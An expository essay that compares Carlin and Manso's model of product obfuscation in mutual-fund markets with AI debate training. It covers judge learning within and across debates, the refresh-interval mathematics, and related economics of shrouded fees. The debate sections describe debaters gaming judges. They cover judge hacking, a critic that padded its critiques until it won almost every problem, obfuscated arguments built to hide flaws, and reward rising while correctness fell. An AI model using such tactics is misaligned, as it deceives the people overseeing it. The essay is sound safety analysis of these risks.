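# Obfuscation versus learning in repeated markets and repeated AI debate training

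## The question in markets and in AI debate

Obfuscation means making a product or an argument harder to evaluate in order to benefit from the evaluator's confusion. Economists study it in retail markets, where buyers know less than the firms selling to them. AI safety researchers face a similar problem in debate training, where AI models argue before a judge and learn from the judge's verdicts. Buyers and judges can learn from experience, but sellers and debaters can respond by changing what buyers and judges have to learn. It is not obvious which side gains an advantage in the long run.

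Money funds, which are low-risk mutual funds that hold short-term debt, give a simple case because two of them may differ in little except their fees. *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication* (Carlin and Manso, 2010) describes a provider that sells two such funds, one cheaper than the other. Informed buyers choose the cheap fund, and uninformed buyers choose at random. If half the buyers are informed at the start, a quarter of all buyers choose the expensive fund. Over time, uninformed buyers learn which fund is cheap from the financial press or a colleague, and the expensive fund loses customers. Once four in five of them have learned, only one buyer in twenty still overpays. The provider then adds a third fund with low fees and gradually raises the fees of the old cheap one. Experts notice and switch, but everyone else's knowledge of which fund is cheap is now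 out of date.

The example draws on how real funds set fees, which Christoffersen and Musto studied in *Demand Curves and the Pricing of Money Management* (2002). They found that past investor departures influence what a retail fund charges today, which makes sense if the investors who watch performance leave first and the inattentive stay. They found no such effect in institutional funds. This is good evidence that funds set fees according to how attentive their remaining investors are, but weaker evidence that anyone launches a new fund to confuse people.

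Some terms from this market will carry over to AI. Sophistication is the share of buyers who can currently pick the best product. A refresh is a change of products that returns sophistication to its starting level, and the refresh interval is the time a firm optimally waits between refreshes. The expert share is the share of buyers whom a refresh never confuses. Learning speed is the rate at which uninformed buyers catch up after a refresh. Manso explained the idea less formally in an MIT news office article, *When a little knowledge really is dangerous* (2010), saying that unsophisticated investors may learn a little, but firms have plenty of room to change what they sell in response. Firms had many products to adjust. Carlin and Manso cite a 2007 count of 8,029 mutual funds in 21,631 share classes, which are versions of a fund with different fee arrangements.

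### How AI debate works

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is easy when the developer has the ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of any judge. The standard example is a mathematics problem with an answer key. Without ground truth, a judge has to score the answer, and the judge may understand the question less well than the model does.

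Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way round this in *AI safety via debate*. They observed that people can often recognise good work that they could not do themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks people cannot even do that, because the flaw in an answer is too subtle to spot unaided. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong, so the first model needs a chance to reply. Continuing this exchange leads to a debate between the two models.

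In AI debate, two models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and a human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Both debaters can be copies of a single model (self-play), so whenever one side improves, the other faces a harder opponent. After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask for the answer directly.

Later researchers often give the debaters different roles, with a proposer offering an answer and a critic attacking it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for instance, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one Gemini model in both roles and use a smaller Gemini model as the judge.

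Debate is meant to help a weaker judge get closer to the truth by having the debaters narrow the question. Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. The proposer says Alaska. The critic says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is persuaded. The proposer then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the critic answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every possible destination, because the debaters have narrowed the argument to one fact about passports. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in such a game than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical matter and say the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others.

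In their second, more mathematical example, the proposer states how many prime numbers there are up to some large N. Nobody can check that by hand, so the proposer must also state the count up to N/2. If the total is false, the count for at least one half of the range is also false, and the critic says which. They then split that half in the same way, and repeat. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty splits leave a single number, and the judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime. This exposes a false total, provided the critic can tell at each split which half has the false count.

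Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge that can do only a modest amount of calculation (polynomial time) can handle problems in the class NP by checking a single answer with supporting evidence. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle anything in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which covers every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They offer it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to match it.

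Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a more practical hypothetical example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where one model writes a large software change and another reviews it. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The proposer traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a single call to an outside library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version. A human can look up the version number in a minute without having read the rest of the code.

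The 2018 paper also contains a small experiment with handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Letting the liar change its claimed digit during the game cut that to 74.4%.

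The remaining successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The paper suggests this may be because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could never point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. A judge that remembered past games might still have learned to be wary of a claimed 8, but this judge had no such memory.

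That kind of pattern makes people nervous about debate. The reward goes to whoever persuades the judge, and a debater can do that by being right or by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called judge hacking. Irving and colleagues concede that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but nobody has a definition of honesty to use in the reward, and the debaters could then collude on a consistent pair of lies. Debate therefore relies on the opponent as a safeguard, but the opponent is also rewarded for winning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues put no word limit on the critic, and its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length.

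### Learning within a debate and learning across debates

A judge who hears a debate about Bali may learn something about passports. Most research on debate concerns this kind of learning, which happens within a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges start with a belief about a topic, read two sides arguing over it, and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on coding and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference. The judge seems to have relied largely on the critic's knowledge.

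None of this makes the judge harder to fool in later debates. For that, the judge has to learn across debates. For example, if long critiques have often turned out to be padding, it can learn to give the next one less weight. A judge's sophistication here is the share of misleading arguments it currently sees through. A refresh corresponds to a change in misleading tactics that returns this share to its starting level, and the expert share corresponds to whatever skill survives the change. The rest of the discussion is about learning across debates, which is the kind that resembles learning in the money-fund market.

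A judge's accuracy is easy to confuse with its learning, because accuracy can rise during training even when the judge has learned nothing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) reports a rise in accuracy, but the judge was never trained on the debaters' transcripts. Its accuracy rose because the debaters had become more informative. A judge could also improve steadily while its accuracy falls, if the debaters' tricks improve faster.

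The kind of judge an experiment uses therefore matters a good deal. A fixed judge is a model whose weights do not change while the debaters train, whereas developers retrain an updated judge along the way on earlier debates or outputs. A fixed judge can become better informed within each debate, but it carries nothing over to the next, so a trick that works on it once will keep working unless the opposing debater learns to expose it.

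In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues mention that people might become better judges with teaching or practice, but do not develop the idea. They also consider debaters who remember past debates, and argue that memory should not matter because, in a repeated contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player does at least as well by treating each game separately. That seems right for two perfect players and an unchanging judge, but it does not obviously hold when the judge's blind spots change over time, since a tactic's value then depends on how often the judge has seen it.

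The digit experiment used a fixed judge because training the judge alongside the debaters would have required giving it the right answers, and debate is supposed to work where nobody has them. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about training in general, that anyone who has the right answers can use them to reward the model directly, without a judge. The lack of known answers complicates the comparison with money funds. A fund buyer who has overpaid can find the fee in a prospectus, but a judge that has accepted a false argument may never get evidence of the mistake. An updated judge has to learn from the cases where the truth is discovered, and what it learns may not hold in the others.

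### Obfuscated arguments

Even with plenty of feedback, a judge can learn to recognise bad arguments only if they differ visibly from good ones, as many do. A debater may dodge questions, use a vague phrase and decide later what it meant, or string together true statements that leave a false impression. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, saw all of these tactics in 2020 when they tried debate with human debaters and judges, and they devised rules to counter them. Against vagueness, for example, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the later argument, so it can't tailor its answer to it. A judge might also learn to recognise such tactics with experience, as people do with salesmen.

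Barnes and Christiano had no countermeasure for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know the conclusion is false. Nearly all of its steps are sound, and the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that the number is composite, so at least one claim must be false. To say which, it would have to find out where the factors lie, and RSA encryption relies on that being difficult. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably see through this case,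 because factoring is known to be hard and failing to find the factors therefore proves little. They were more worried about the physics questions in their debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments that nobody could tell from honest ones.

A dishonest debater can easily build an obfuscated argument. The debater supports the assigned answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If the original answer is false, the argument will contain several false claims, and the debater need not know which they are.

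Experience may not help a judge much here, because in both the honest and the dishonest case, one debater defends a complicated argument and the other says it probably contains an error. The judge could learn to distrust all long arguments, but would then reject many correct ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a version of that bargain but change the rules instead of the judge. In their protocol, the critic no longer has to find the flaw and instead assigns a probability to each of the proposer's supporting claims. The proposer must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If neither side can locate a flaw, the critic wins. They prove that an honest critic can beat a dishonest proposer on average with a comparable amount of computation. The drawback is that a proposer also loses when its argument is correct but delicate, meaning that small changes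 in the probabilities would upset the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The proof covers idealised debaters and does not show whether training would produce them.

### Three possible outcomes

If judges learn across debates, they may eventually be able to see through debaters' tricks permanently. In Carlin and Manso's market model, this happens to buyers when confusing them costs a fund provider more than it earns. The provider then never changes its funds, and buyers eventually work out which is best. Debate judges might reach the same point if the supply of tricks is limited, or if new tricks are similar enough to old ones that spotting one helps a judge spot the next.

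Alternatively, the two sides may cycle. The judge learns to resist a tactic and its error rate falls, then the debaters find another tactic and the error rate rises again. Irving and colleagues worried about a different cycle, in which the judge does not change. Both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, so whichever one starts lying again wins. They suggest training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages, which can sometimes prevent such cycles. Training the judge against a similar pool might help it remember how to resist old tactics, but the pool cannot include tactics that no debater has yet discovered.

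The judge may also stay behind the debaters. They may find new tactics faster than the judge learns to recognise them, or settle on obfuscated arguments, which give the judge little to recognise. A developer without ground truth could easily mistake this for success, because the scores would look fine. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a fixed judge with no critic to oppose it, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, which they could see only because they had an answer key.

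## The Carlin and Manso model of repeated obfuscation

Carlin and Manso's model gives exact conditions under which buyers eventually catch up for good, and under which they repeatedly catch up and fall back. The model also produces the remaining outcome, in which learners stay behind, when buyers learn very slowly. Nearly all of these results follow from one firm's decision about how long to wait before changing its products.

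### The buyers and the provider

The model generalises the money-fund example. A single provider sells a family of funds to a large population of buyers. Each buyer holds one fund at a time, and one fund in the family is always clearly the best. A fraction x0 of the buyers are experts, and the rest are non-experts, who pick at random until they learn which fund is best.

Sophistication, written x, includes the experts and whichever non-experts happen to be informed at the time, so it never falls below x0.

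Each year, the provider earns *a* from an informed buyer and a larger amount, *b*, from an uninformed one. (Carlin and Manso name no unit of time, but the 3% interest rate in their example suggests years.) Suppose the cheaper of the two money funds earns the provider 10 a year per customer and the more expensive one earns 20. An informed buyer then brings in 10, while an uninformed buyer, who is equally likely to hold either fund, brings in 15 on average.

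If the whole population counts as 1, total profit per year is ax + b(1 − x), or a + (b − a)(1 − x). The provider earns a from every buyer, plus an extra b − a from each one who is currently confused. The total extra profit shrinks as buyers learn.

Sophistication keeps rising as long as the provider leaves its funds alone. Carlin and Manso write this as dx = f(λ, x)dt, meaning that sophistication rises by f(λ, x)dt over a very short time dt. The function f depends on the learning speed λ and may also depend on how many buyers already know. They assume little about f except that it is positive and increases with λ, so their general results cover both buyers who learn from the financial press and buyers who learn from colleagues.

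At any moment the provider can pay a fixed cost c for a refresh, which returns sophistication to x0. The provider picks its refresh dates to maximise total future profits minus refresh costs, both discounted at an interest rate r.

### Why the best plan is a fixed cycle

The provider can choose any list of refresh dates, such as two quick refreshes followed by a long pause. Carlin and Manso prove that it can't do better than to wait the same length of time, t*, before every refresh. Each refresh returns the market to its initial state, so the wait that was best at the start is best again.

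To prove this, let V be the value today of the best plan that repeats one interval forever. Suppose the provider follows any other plan until the first refresh and then switches to the best repeating plan. This is worth at most V, because V already reflects the best choice of interval. The same reasoning applies if the provider switches after any number of refreshes. As the switch moves further into the future, the payoffs after it are worth less and less today, so following the other plan forever is also worth at most V.

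### When the provider refreshes

This leaves the provider with a single number to choose. Write π(t) for its yearly profit at a time t after the last refresh. The best interval solves

(1 − e^(−rt)) π(t) − r ∫₀ᵗ e^(−rs) π(s) ds + rc = 0.

The equation can be rearranged as π(t*) = r(V − c). Refreshing would give the provider a fresh market worth V at a cost of c, and multiplying the net gain, V − c, by the interest rate r converts it into a yearly income. The provider should wait while its current profit is above that income and refresh when profit falls to that level.

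When interest rates are very low, the rule simplifies, and the best time to refresh is when current profit falls to the average profit over a whole cycle, after refresh costs. Biologists use the same rule for foraging animals. An animal eating berries should leave a bush once the bush yields less per minute than the average for the area, counting time spent walking between bushes.

At t = 0 the left side of the equation equals rc, which is positive, so the provider never refreshes continuously. The left side then falls steadily as buyers learn, and t* is the time at which it reaches zero. If it never does, the provider never refreshes. It reaches zero if and only if c is below a ceiling. The ceiling is the present value of the profit above its long-run level that a provider would earn if it started with a fresh market and never refreshed again.

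Carlin and Manso then show how the interval responds to the provider's profits and costs. A higher b shortens it, because confused buyers are worth more. A higher a lengthens it, because the provider loses less when a buyer learns, and so does a higher c, because the provider must have more lost profit to win back before it will pay that cost. They predict from this that groups of funds with more widely dispersed prices should see more product changes and more redundant funds. They knew of no test of this prediction when they wrote.

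### An example with buyers who learn alone

To get numerical results, Carlin and Manso need a specific learning process, which they adapt from earlier work. In *Information Percolation in Large Markets*, Duffie and Manso (2007) studied traders who meet at random and tell each other how likely they think some uncertain event is. In one extension, the traders also receive private news at random times. Carlin and Manso remove the meetings and make each piece of news either completely informative or worthless.

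What remains is a market of buyers who learn alone, for instance by reading a prospectus. Each uninformed buyer has the same chance of finding the best fund in the next week, however long they have already been in the dark. On average it takes 1/λ years. The learning equation becomes dx = λ(1 − x)dt, and its solution is

x = 1 − (1 − x0)e^(−λt).

The uninformed share starts at 1 − x0 and shrinks at a constant percentage rate. Each buyer in this market is either informed or uninformed, whereas Duffie and Manso's traders gradually become more certain.

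In the paper's example, half the buyers are experts (x0 = 0.5), profits are a = 10 and b = 15, a refresh costs c = 1 and the interest rate is r = 0.03. Right after a refresh, the provider earns 12.5 a year. If it then did nothing, its profit would fall towards 10.

With λ = 1, an uninformed buyer takes a year on average to find the best fund, and the provider refreshes about every 1.4 years. By then sophistication has risen from 50% to about 88%, and yearly profit has fallen to 10.62. This fits the rule above, since V is about 355 and 3% of 354 is 10.62. A provider that never refreshed would be worth about 336, so refreshing adds a little under 6% to the value of the business.

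The interval is quite sensitive to the other numbers. Raising b from 15 to 20 cuts it to about 0.8 years. Raising a from 10 to 12 lengthens it to about 2.3 years, and raising c from 1 to 1.5 lengthens it to about 2.1. If a refresh costs more than about 2.43, the provider does not refresh its funds.

### Why the interval is U-shaped in learning speed

The effect of learning speed is less obvious. Carlin and Manso prove that the refresh interval is long when buyers learn very slowly and long again when they learn very fast, with a dip in between, and they plot the resulting U for this example. Solving their equations at several speeds gives these values:

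| Learning speed (λ) | Years between refreshes | Informed just before a refresh | Uninformed on average | Refresh cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.19 | 64% | 43% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 88% | 27% | 0.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.36 | 91% | 23% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 98% | 16% | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | never | – | falls towards 0% | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, an uninformed buyer needs ten years on average to find the best fund. A year after a refresh, the provider's profit has fallen only from 12.5 to 12.26. Another refresh would recover very little, so the provider waits more than three years. If buyers learned somewhat faster, profit would fall sooner and the provider would refresh sooner, which produces the downward slope of the U.

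At λ = 2, the average buyer needs only six months to learn which fund is best, so a refresh earns well for a few months and then hardly anything. Even if the provider never refreshed again, it would earn only 1.25 of extra profit, ignoring interest, for a cost of 1. To make a profit, the provider has to collect nearly all of that 1.25 before it pays for another refresh, and by then 98% of buyers know which fund is best. As λ rises further, the provider waits longer between refreshes. Above λ = 2.47, no wait is long enough to make refreshing profitable, so the provider stops.

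The provider stops refreshing altogether above a certain learning speed, but at the slow end of the U it refreshes less often without ever stopping. At λ = 0.01, when a buyer takes a century on average to learn, it still refreshes about every 9.7 years. Carlin and Manso argue in their appendix that refreshing also stops at some low speed, but this is mistaken for buyers who learn alone, because the ceiling on c rises as learning slows and each confused buyer stays profitable for longer. Their result that the interval between refreshes grows without limit as λ approaches zero still holds.

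A very slow market closely resembles the outcome in which the learners stay behind. At λ = 0.1, sophistication moves only between 50% and 64%. The provider seldom obfuscates, because most of the non-experts are still confused from the last time it did.

### What decides whether refreshing continues

The condition for refreshing to go on forever has a simple form if we ignore interest, which makes little difference in the example. Carlin and Manso don't write it in this form, but it follows from their equations in a few lines.

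Straight after a refresh, a fraction 1 − x0 of buyers are uninformed, and each brings in an extra b − a a year. The provider's extra profit therefore starts at (b − a)(1 − x0) per year and shrinks at rate λ. Over a cycle of length t it adds up to

(b − a)(1 − x0)(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

This total never exceeds (b − a)(1 − x0)/λ, however long the cycle. That limit is the extra profit per confused buyer, times the number of confused buyers, times the average time each one stays confused. If the limit is below c, no refresh can pay for itself. If it is above c, a refresh pays for itself as long as the provider waits long enough before the next one. With the same wait, the same calculation applies to every later refresh, so those pay for themselves too.

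Multiplying both sides by λ gives the condition. Refreshing continues forever if

λc < (b − a)(1 − x0),

and otherwise it never happens. In the example the right side is 2.5 and c is 1, so the provider keeps refreshing as long as λ is below 2.5. Including interest lowers the limit slightly, to 2.47.

Either all buyers eventually learn which fund is best, or the provider keeps refreshing indefinitely. It never refreshes a few times and then stops. A small change in learning speed near the limit can therefore move the market from one regime to the other. The change is fairly mild, though, because just below the limit the refreshes are already far apart and almost everyone is informed for most of the cycle.

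When refreshing does pay, the provider chooses the interval that gives it the highest average profit per year. Setting the derivative of that average to zero gives

1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt) = λc / [(b − a)(1 − x0)].

The left side rises from 0 towards 1 as t increases, so a solution exists exactly when the right side is below 1, which is the same condition as before. The formula also gives the bottom of the U, where the provider refreshes most often. For any values of a, b, c and x0, this happens when λ is about 54% of the speed at which the provider would stop refreshing, or about 1.3 in the example. Below that speed, faster learning makes refreshes more frequent.

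### Whether faster learning leaves buyers more confused

More frequent refreshes seem bad for buyers. Carlin and Manso write in their abstract that efforts to help investors learn may lead providers to obfuscate more, "further disorienting investors and decreasing overall welfare". Manso went further, telling MIT News that "small increments of education can hurt everyone."

The paper does not calculate the average share of buyers who are uninformed over a whole cycle, but its equations imply that this share falls as λ rises. When λ rises from 0.1 to 1, the provider refreshes more than twice as often, yet the average uninformed share falls from 43% to 27%. At λ = 2 it is 16%. Buyers lose their knowledge more often, but they regain it so much faster that they spend less of their time uninformed.

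This result doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. In the equation for the best interval, λ appears only in the combinations λt and λc, so doubling the learning speed has the same effect on how much buyers learn before each refresh as doubling the cost of refreshing. A provider with a higher cost to recover lets more buyers learn before it pays again. Faster learning therefore always means that more buyers learn before each refresh, even if the interval is shorter, and this lowers the average uninformed share. The argument still holds when the provider discounts future profits. It also applies to any learning process in which λ only sets the pace, including one that Carlin and Manso examine in which buyers learn from each other.

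Buyers in the example also overpay less when they learn faster. Their total overpayment is (b − a) times the average uninformed share, or 2.14 a year at λ = 0.1, 1.35 at λ = 1 and 0.78 at λ = 2. The provider's extra profit from confused buyers, after refresh costs, falls from 1.83 a year to 0.63 and then to 0.13.

Carlin and Manso can still say that welfare falls, because economists usually define welfare as the total gain to buyers and the provider together. An overpayment moves money from buyers to the provider, so it leaves the total unchanged. Refreshing lowers the total because the provider spends money on changes that don't improve anyone's fund. This cost is the only welfare loss in the basic model. It rises from 0.31 a year at λ = 0.1 to 0.72 at λ = 1, peaks near λ = 1.3 and then falls to zero.

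So the claim about welfare is right by that measure, over the range of speeds in which refreshes become more frequent. But someone who cares mainly about small investors would accept an extra 0.41 a year of waste at the fund company to reduce overpayments by 0.79 a year. For a comparison with debate training, the average uninformed share is more useful, because the concern there is how often the judge accepts misleading arguments.

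The phrase about disorienting investors is harder to assess, because it could mean several things. If it means that more people are confused at a typical moment, it is wrong for this model, though there are brief exceptions. Suppose a slower market with λ = 0.1 and a faster one with λ = 1 start out together. When the faster market has its first refresh, after 1.4 years, its uninformed share jumps back to 50%, while the slower market's is 44%. Within two months the faster market again has the smaller uninformed share.

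The phrase is right if it means that people have to start again more often. At λ = 0.1, a typical non-expert loses what they have learned about once every twelve years. At λ = 1 this happens every 1.9 years, and at λ = 2 every 1.6 years. Carlin and Manso seem to mean something like this, because they write in a footnote that more frequent refreshes make keeping up more costly.

In the basic model learning is free, so having to start again does buyers no harm beyond the overpayments already counted. If learning took effort, faster learning could leave them worse off. Going from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1 saves buyers 0.79 a year in overpayments, but they also do more than six times as much learning. They would be worse off overall if finding the best fund cost each of them more than about 3.5, or roughly eight months' worth of overpaying. That seems high for looking up a fee, though perhaps not for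 comparing pension plans. Carlin and Manso discuss such learning costs but don't quantify them, so their paper doesn't show how often faster learning would leave buyers worse off.

### What a refresh can do in the model

All of these results depend on Carlin and Manso's generous assumptions that a refresh always works, costs the same every time and erases everything the non-experts have learned.

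Suppose that half of the refreshes confuse nobody, and that the provider notices each failure straight away and tries again. It then pays for two attempts, on average, for each success, which has the same effect as doubling c. In the example, the provider would stop refreshing at a learning speed of about 1.25 instead of 2.5.

A fixed cost implies that the provider never runs out of new ways to rearrange the funds. The hundredth rearrangement costs the same as the first and is just as confusing. The provider also never gets better at rearranging them, which would lower the cost. This may be reasonable for a fund company over a few years, since fees and share classes can vary in many ways. Over a longer period it is a strong assumption, and the condition for refreshing forever depends on it. With λ = 1, the provider keeps refreshing only while c stays below about 2.43.

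The complete reset is probably the hardest assumption to believe. In the model, a non-expert who has fallen for ten new line-ups of funds is just as likely to fall for the eleventh, and takes just as long to work it out. Real buyers might learn to check the fees whenever a new fund appears.

Even a little lasting knowledge would change the result. Suppose each refresh turned one non-expert in twenty into a permanent expert, with λ = 1 and everything else as in the example. The pool of buyers whom the provider can confuse would shrink by 5% each time, and at most 17 refreshes would cover their cost. The provider would then stop refreshing, and everyone would eventually learn which fund was best. Carlin and Manso rule this out by holding x0 constant from one refresh to the next. Even in a later version of the model that lets buyers pay to become experts, buyers make that choice only once, before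 the first refresh.

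## How teaching, rivals and the cost of new tricks change the economic result

Carlin and Manso's basic market has a single provider, whose customers find the best fund on their own. They later let buyers learn from each other, let some people stay out of the market, and add competing providers. They don't explain why a rival wouldn't expose the trick or why anyone would pay to invent a new one, but other economists have worked on both questions.

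### Buyers who learn from each other

Carlin and Manso model buyers who learn about funds by talking to friends and colleagues. Each buyer meets another at random λ times a year on average, and an uninformed buyer who meets an informed one learns which fund is best. The learning equation becomes dx = λx(1 − x)dt, with an extra x because a meeting helps only if the other person is informed. With λ = 1 and 1% experts, fewer than 3% of buyers know the best fund a year after a refresh.

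This changes what happens when a market gains experts. If buyers learn alone, more experts means fewer people to confuse, so the provider refreshes less often. If buyers learn from each other, experts are also teachers. With no experts at all, nobody ever learns anything and the provider has no reason to refresh. A few experts start knowledge spreading, which gives the provider something to undo. With a great many experts, there is hardly anyone left to confuse. Solving the equations for the earlier example (λ = 1, a = 10, b = 15, c = 1) gives these values:

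| Expert share (x0) | Years between refreshes, learning alone | Years between refreshes, learning from others | Uninformed on average, learning from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 55% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 33% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 14% |

When customers learn from each other, raising the expert share from 1% to 10% makes a provider refresh nearly twice as often and raises its yearly refresh costs from 0.38 to 0.66. This lowers welfare as Carlin and Manso measure it, but the average uninformed share still falls, from 95% to 80%.

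### Small and large education programmes

Carlin and Manso consider two ways for a government to help. It can raise the learning speed by making information easier to find, for instance by subsidising websites or requiring clearer disclosure. It can also raise the share of experts by teaching finance in secondary schools.

Because the refresh interval is U-shaped in learning speed, teaching buyers who learn slowly to learn slightly faster can increase waste, and reducing waste may take a very large improvement. In the example, if buyers learn at λ = 0.1 on their own, a programme would have to make them learn about 25 times faster before the provider spent less on refreshes than it did without the programme. Carlin and Manso even suggest that a government might do better to make learning harder where it is slow, but this makes sense only if overpayments aren't counted.

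School lessons are safer when buyers learn alone, because any rise in the expert share then reduces refreshing. When buyers learn from each other, a small programme in a market with few experts has the effect shown in the table. In *When a little knowledge really is dangerous*, Manso said that educating everyone would remove firms' incentive to obfuscate, but would be "very expensive and hard to do."

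Buyers may also educate themselves. In Carlin and Manso's model, each person can pay once to become an expert, and more people do so as the penalty for being uninformed rises. Carlin and Manso count the time and money spent on this as another loss caused by obfuscation.

Carlin and Manso see some promise in defaults, where an employer places workers in a sensible fund unless they choose another. A worker who accepts the default does as well as an expert without knowing anything. Manso worries that people then stop doing research and have nothing to pass on to each other. This would do the most harm if the default became a bad choice in a market where buyers learn by talking.

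### More buyers and more providers

A refresh costs the same however many customers it confuses, so it is more profitable in a bigger market. In the example with buyers who learn alone, the provider refreshes about every 1.4 years. If only half the population invested, it would wait about 3.1 years, and below roughly 41% it would never refresh. Carlin and Manso predict that funds with broad appeal, such as those that track the S&P 500, should change more often than specialised ones, such as precious-metals funds.

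Campaigns to get more people investing have a drawback, because the newcomers make obfuscation more profitable. Obfuscation may also deter non-experts who expect to overpay, and they then miss the benefits of investing.

Competition has the opposite effect to participation because it divides the confused customers among more firms. In Carlin and Manso's version, providers compete so hard for informed buyers that they earn nothing from them. Uninformed buyers pick a provider at random and pay the most they are willing to. Each of n providers therefore gets 1/n of the uninformed buyers but pays the full cost of its own refreshes, which affects its timing in the same way as multiplying the cost by n. If an uninformed buyer is worth 5 a year and the other numbers are unchanged, two competitors each refresh every 3.1 years; with three, none ever refreshes.

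Carlin and Manso leave open whether adding a rival reduces waste across the industry. With a refresh cost of 1, going from one provider to two reduces total spending on refreshes from 0.72 to 0.64 a year. With a refresh cost of 0.5, the same change raises it from 0.60 to 0.72, because two firms are now paying and neither waits enough longer between refreshes to offset this. Carlin and Manso's equation also treats each provider as if only its own refreshes mattered. If one provider's new funds confused everybody's customers, each firm would presumably prefer to let a rival pay for them.

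Carlin and Manso warn against generalising their result on competition. In a static model that Carlin published in 2009, firms add more complexity when they have more competitors. A firm in that model can confuse the whole market, and confused buyers choose at random among all the firms. Carlin and Manso acknowledge that their result could reverse if a more crowded market were harder to learn about, so that λ or x0 fell as firms entered. Learning seems quite likely to get harder in this way for mutual funds, where a buyer with more providers has more prospectuses to read.

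### Why a rival may not expose the trick

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a firm with honest prices may not win customers by exposing its competitors' pricing tricks, even if the advertising is free and people believe it.

Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which we can assume cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, where Hilton breaks even. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for the room, gives the extras away, and warns Hilton's guests about the $20.

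The guests learn about the extras from Transparent's campaign but still stay at Hilton. They can now avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. Including the inconvenience, Hilton costs them $90, while Transparent costs $100. The campaign has hurt Hilton and helped Hilton's guests, but Transparent has gained no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. They think it applies to mutual funds too, since a company that explains how much fees matter will teach its customers to buy a cheap index fund, on which the company earns very little.

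The argument depends on enough naive guests to pay for the discount. If only 40% of guests bought the extras, Hilton could afford to take just $8 off the room. An informed guest would then face a total of $102, made up of $92 for the room and $10 of nuisance, and Transparent would be cheaper. In general, a hotel can keep hiding the price when the naive share is greater than the cost of avoiding the extra divided by its price, here 10/20, or one half. Charges that informed customers can avoid cheaply are therefore the easiest to keep hidden.

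Gabaix and Laibson also let naive customers learn. Suppose a bank customer meets the same fee ten times, and avoiding it costs half as much as paying it. If naive customers pay eight times before they catch on, banks can keep hiding the fee when more than 62.5% of customers start out naive. If they catch on after five, that share would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. Learning therefore weakens any particular trick in their model, and they expect a hidden fee to start high and fall as people find out about it.

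Gabaix and Laibson doubt that this ends hidden fees in general, because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms find new ways to hide fees. One example, recent at the time, was a Chase credit card with a 0% rate on balances transferred from other cards. The small print let Chase apply repayments to the interest-free balance first, while new purchases kept collecting interest. This is much the same cycle as in Carlin and Manso's market, but Gabaix and Laibson don't model where the new methods come from. In their formal version with learning, firms choose only once what to hide.

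### Who would pay to invent a new trick

Carlin and Manso assume that a provider can always buy another refresh at the same price. But someone has to invent the new product first, and many financial tricks are contract terms that competitors can copy as soon as they read them. Economists usually expect firms to spend too little on inventions that others can copy. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka ask in *Exploitative Innovation* (2016) when a firm would pay to develop such an invention anyway.

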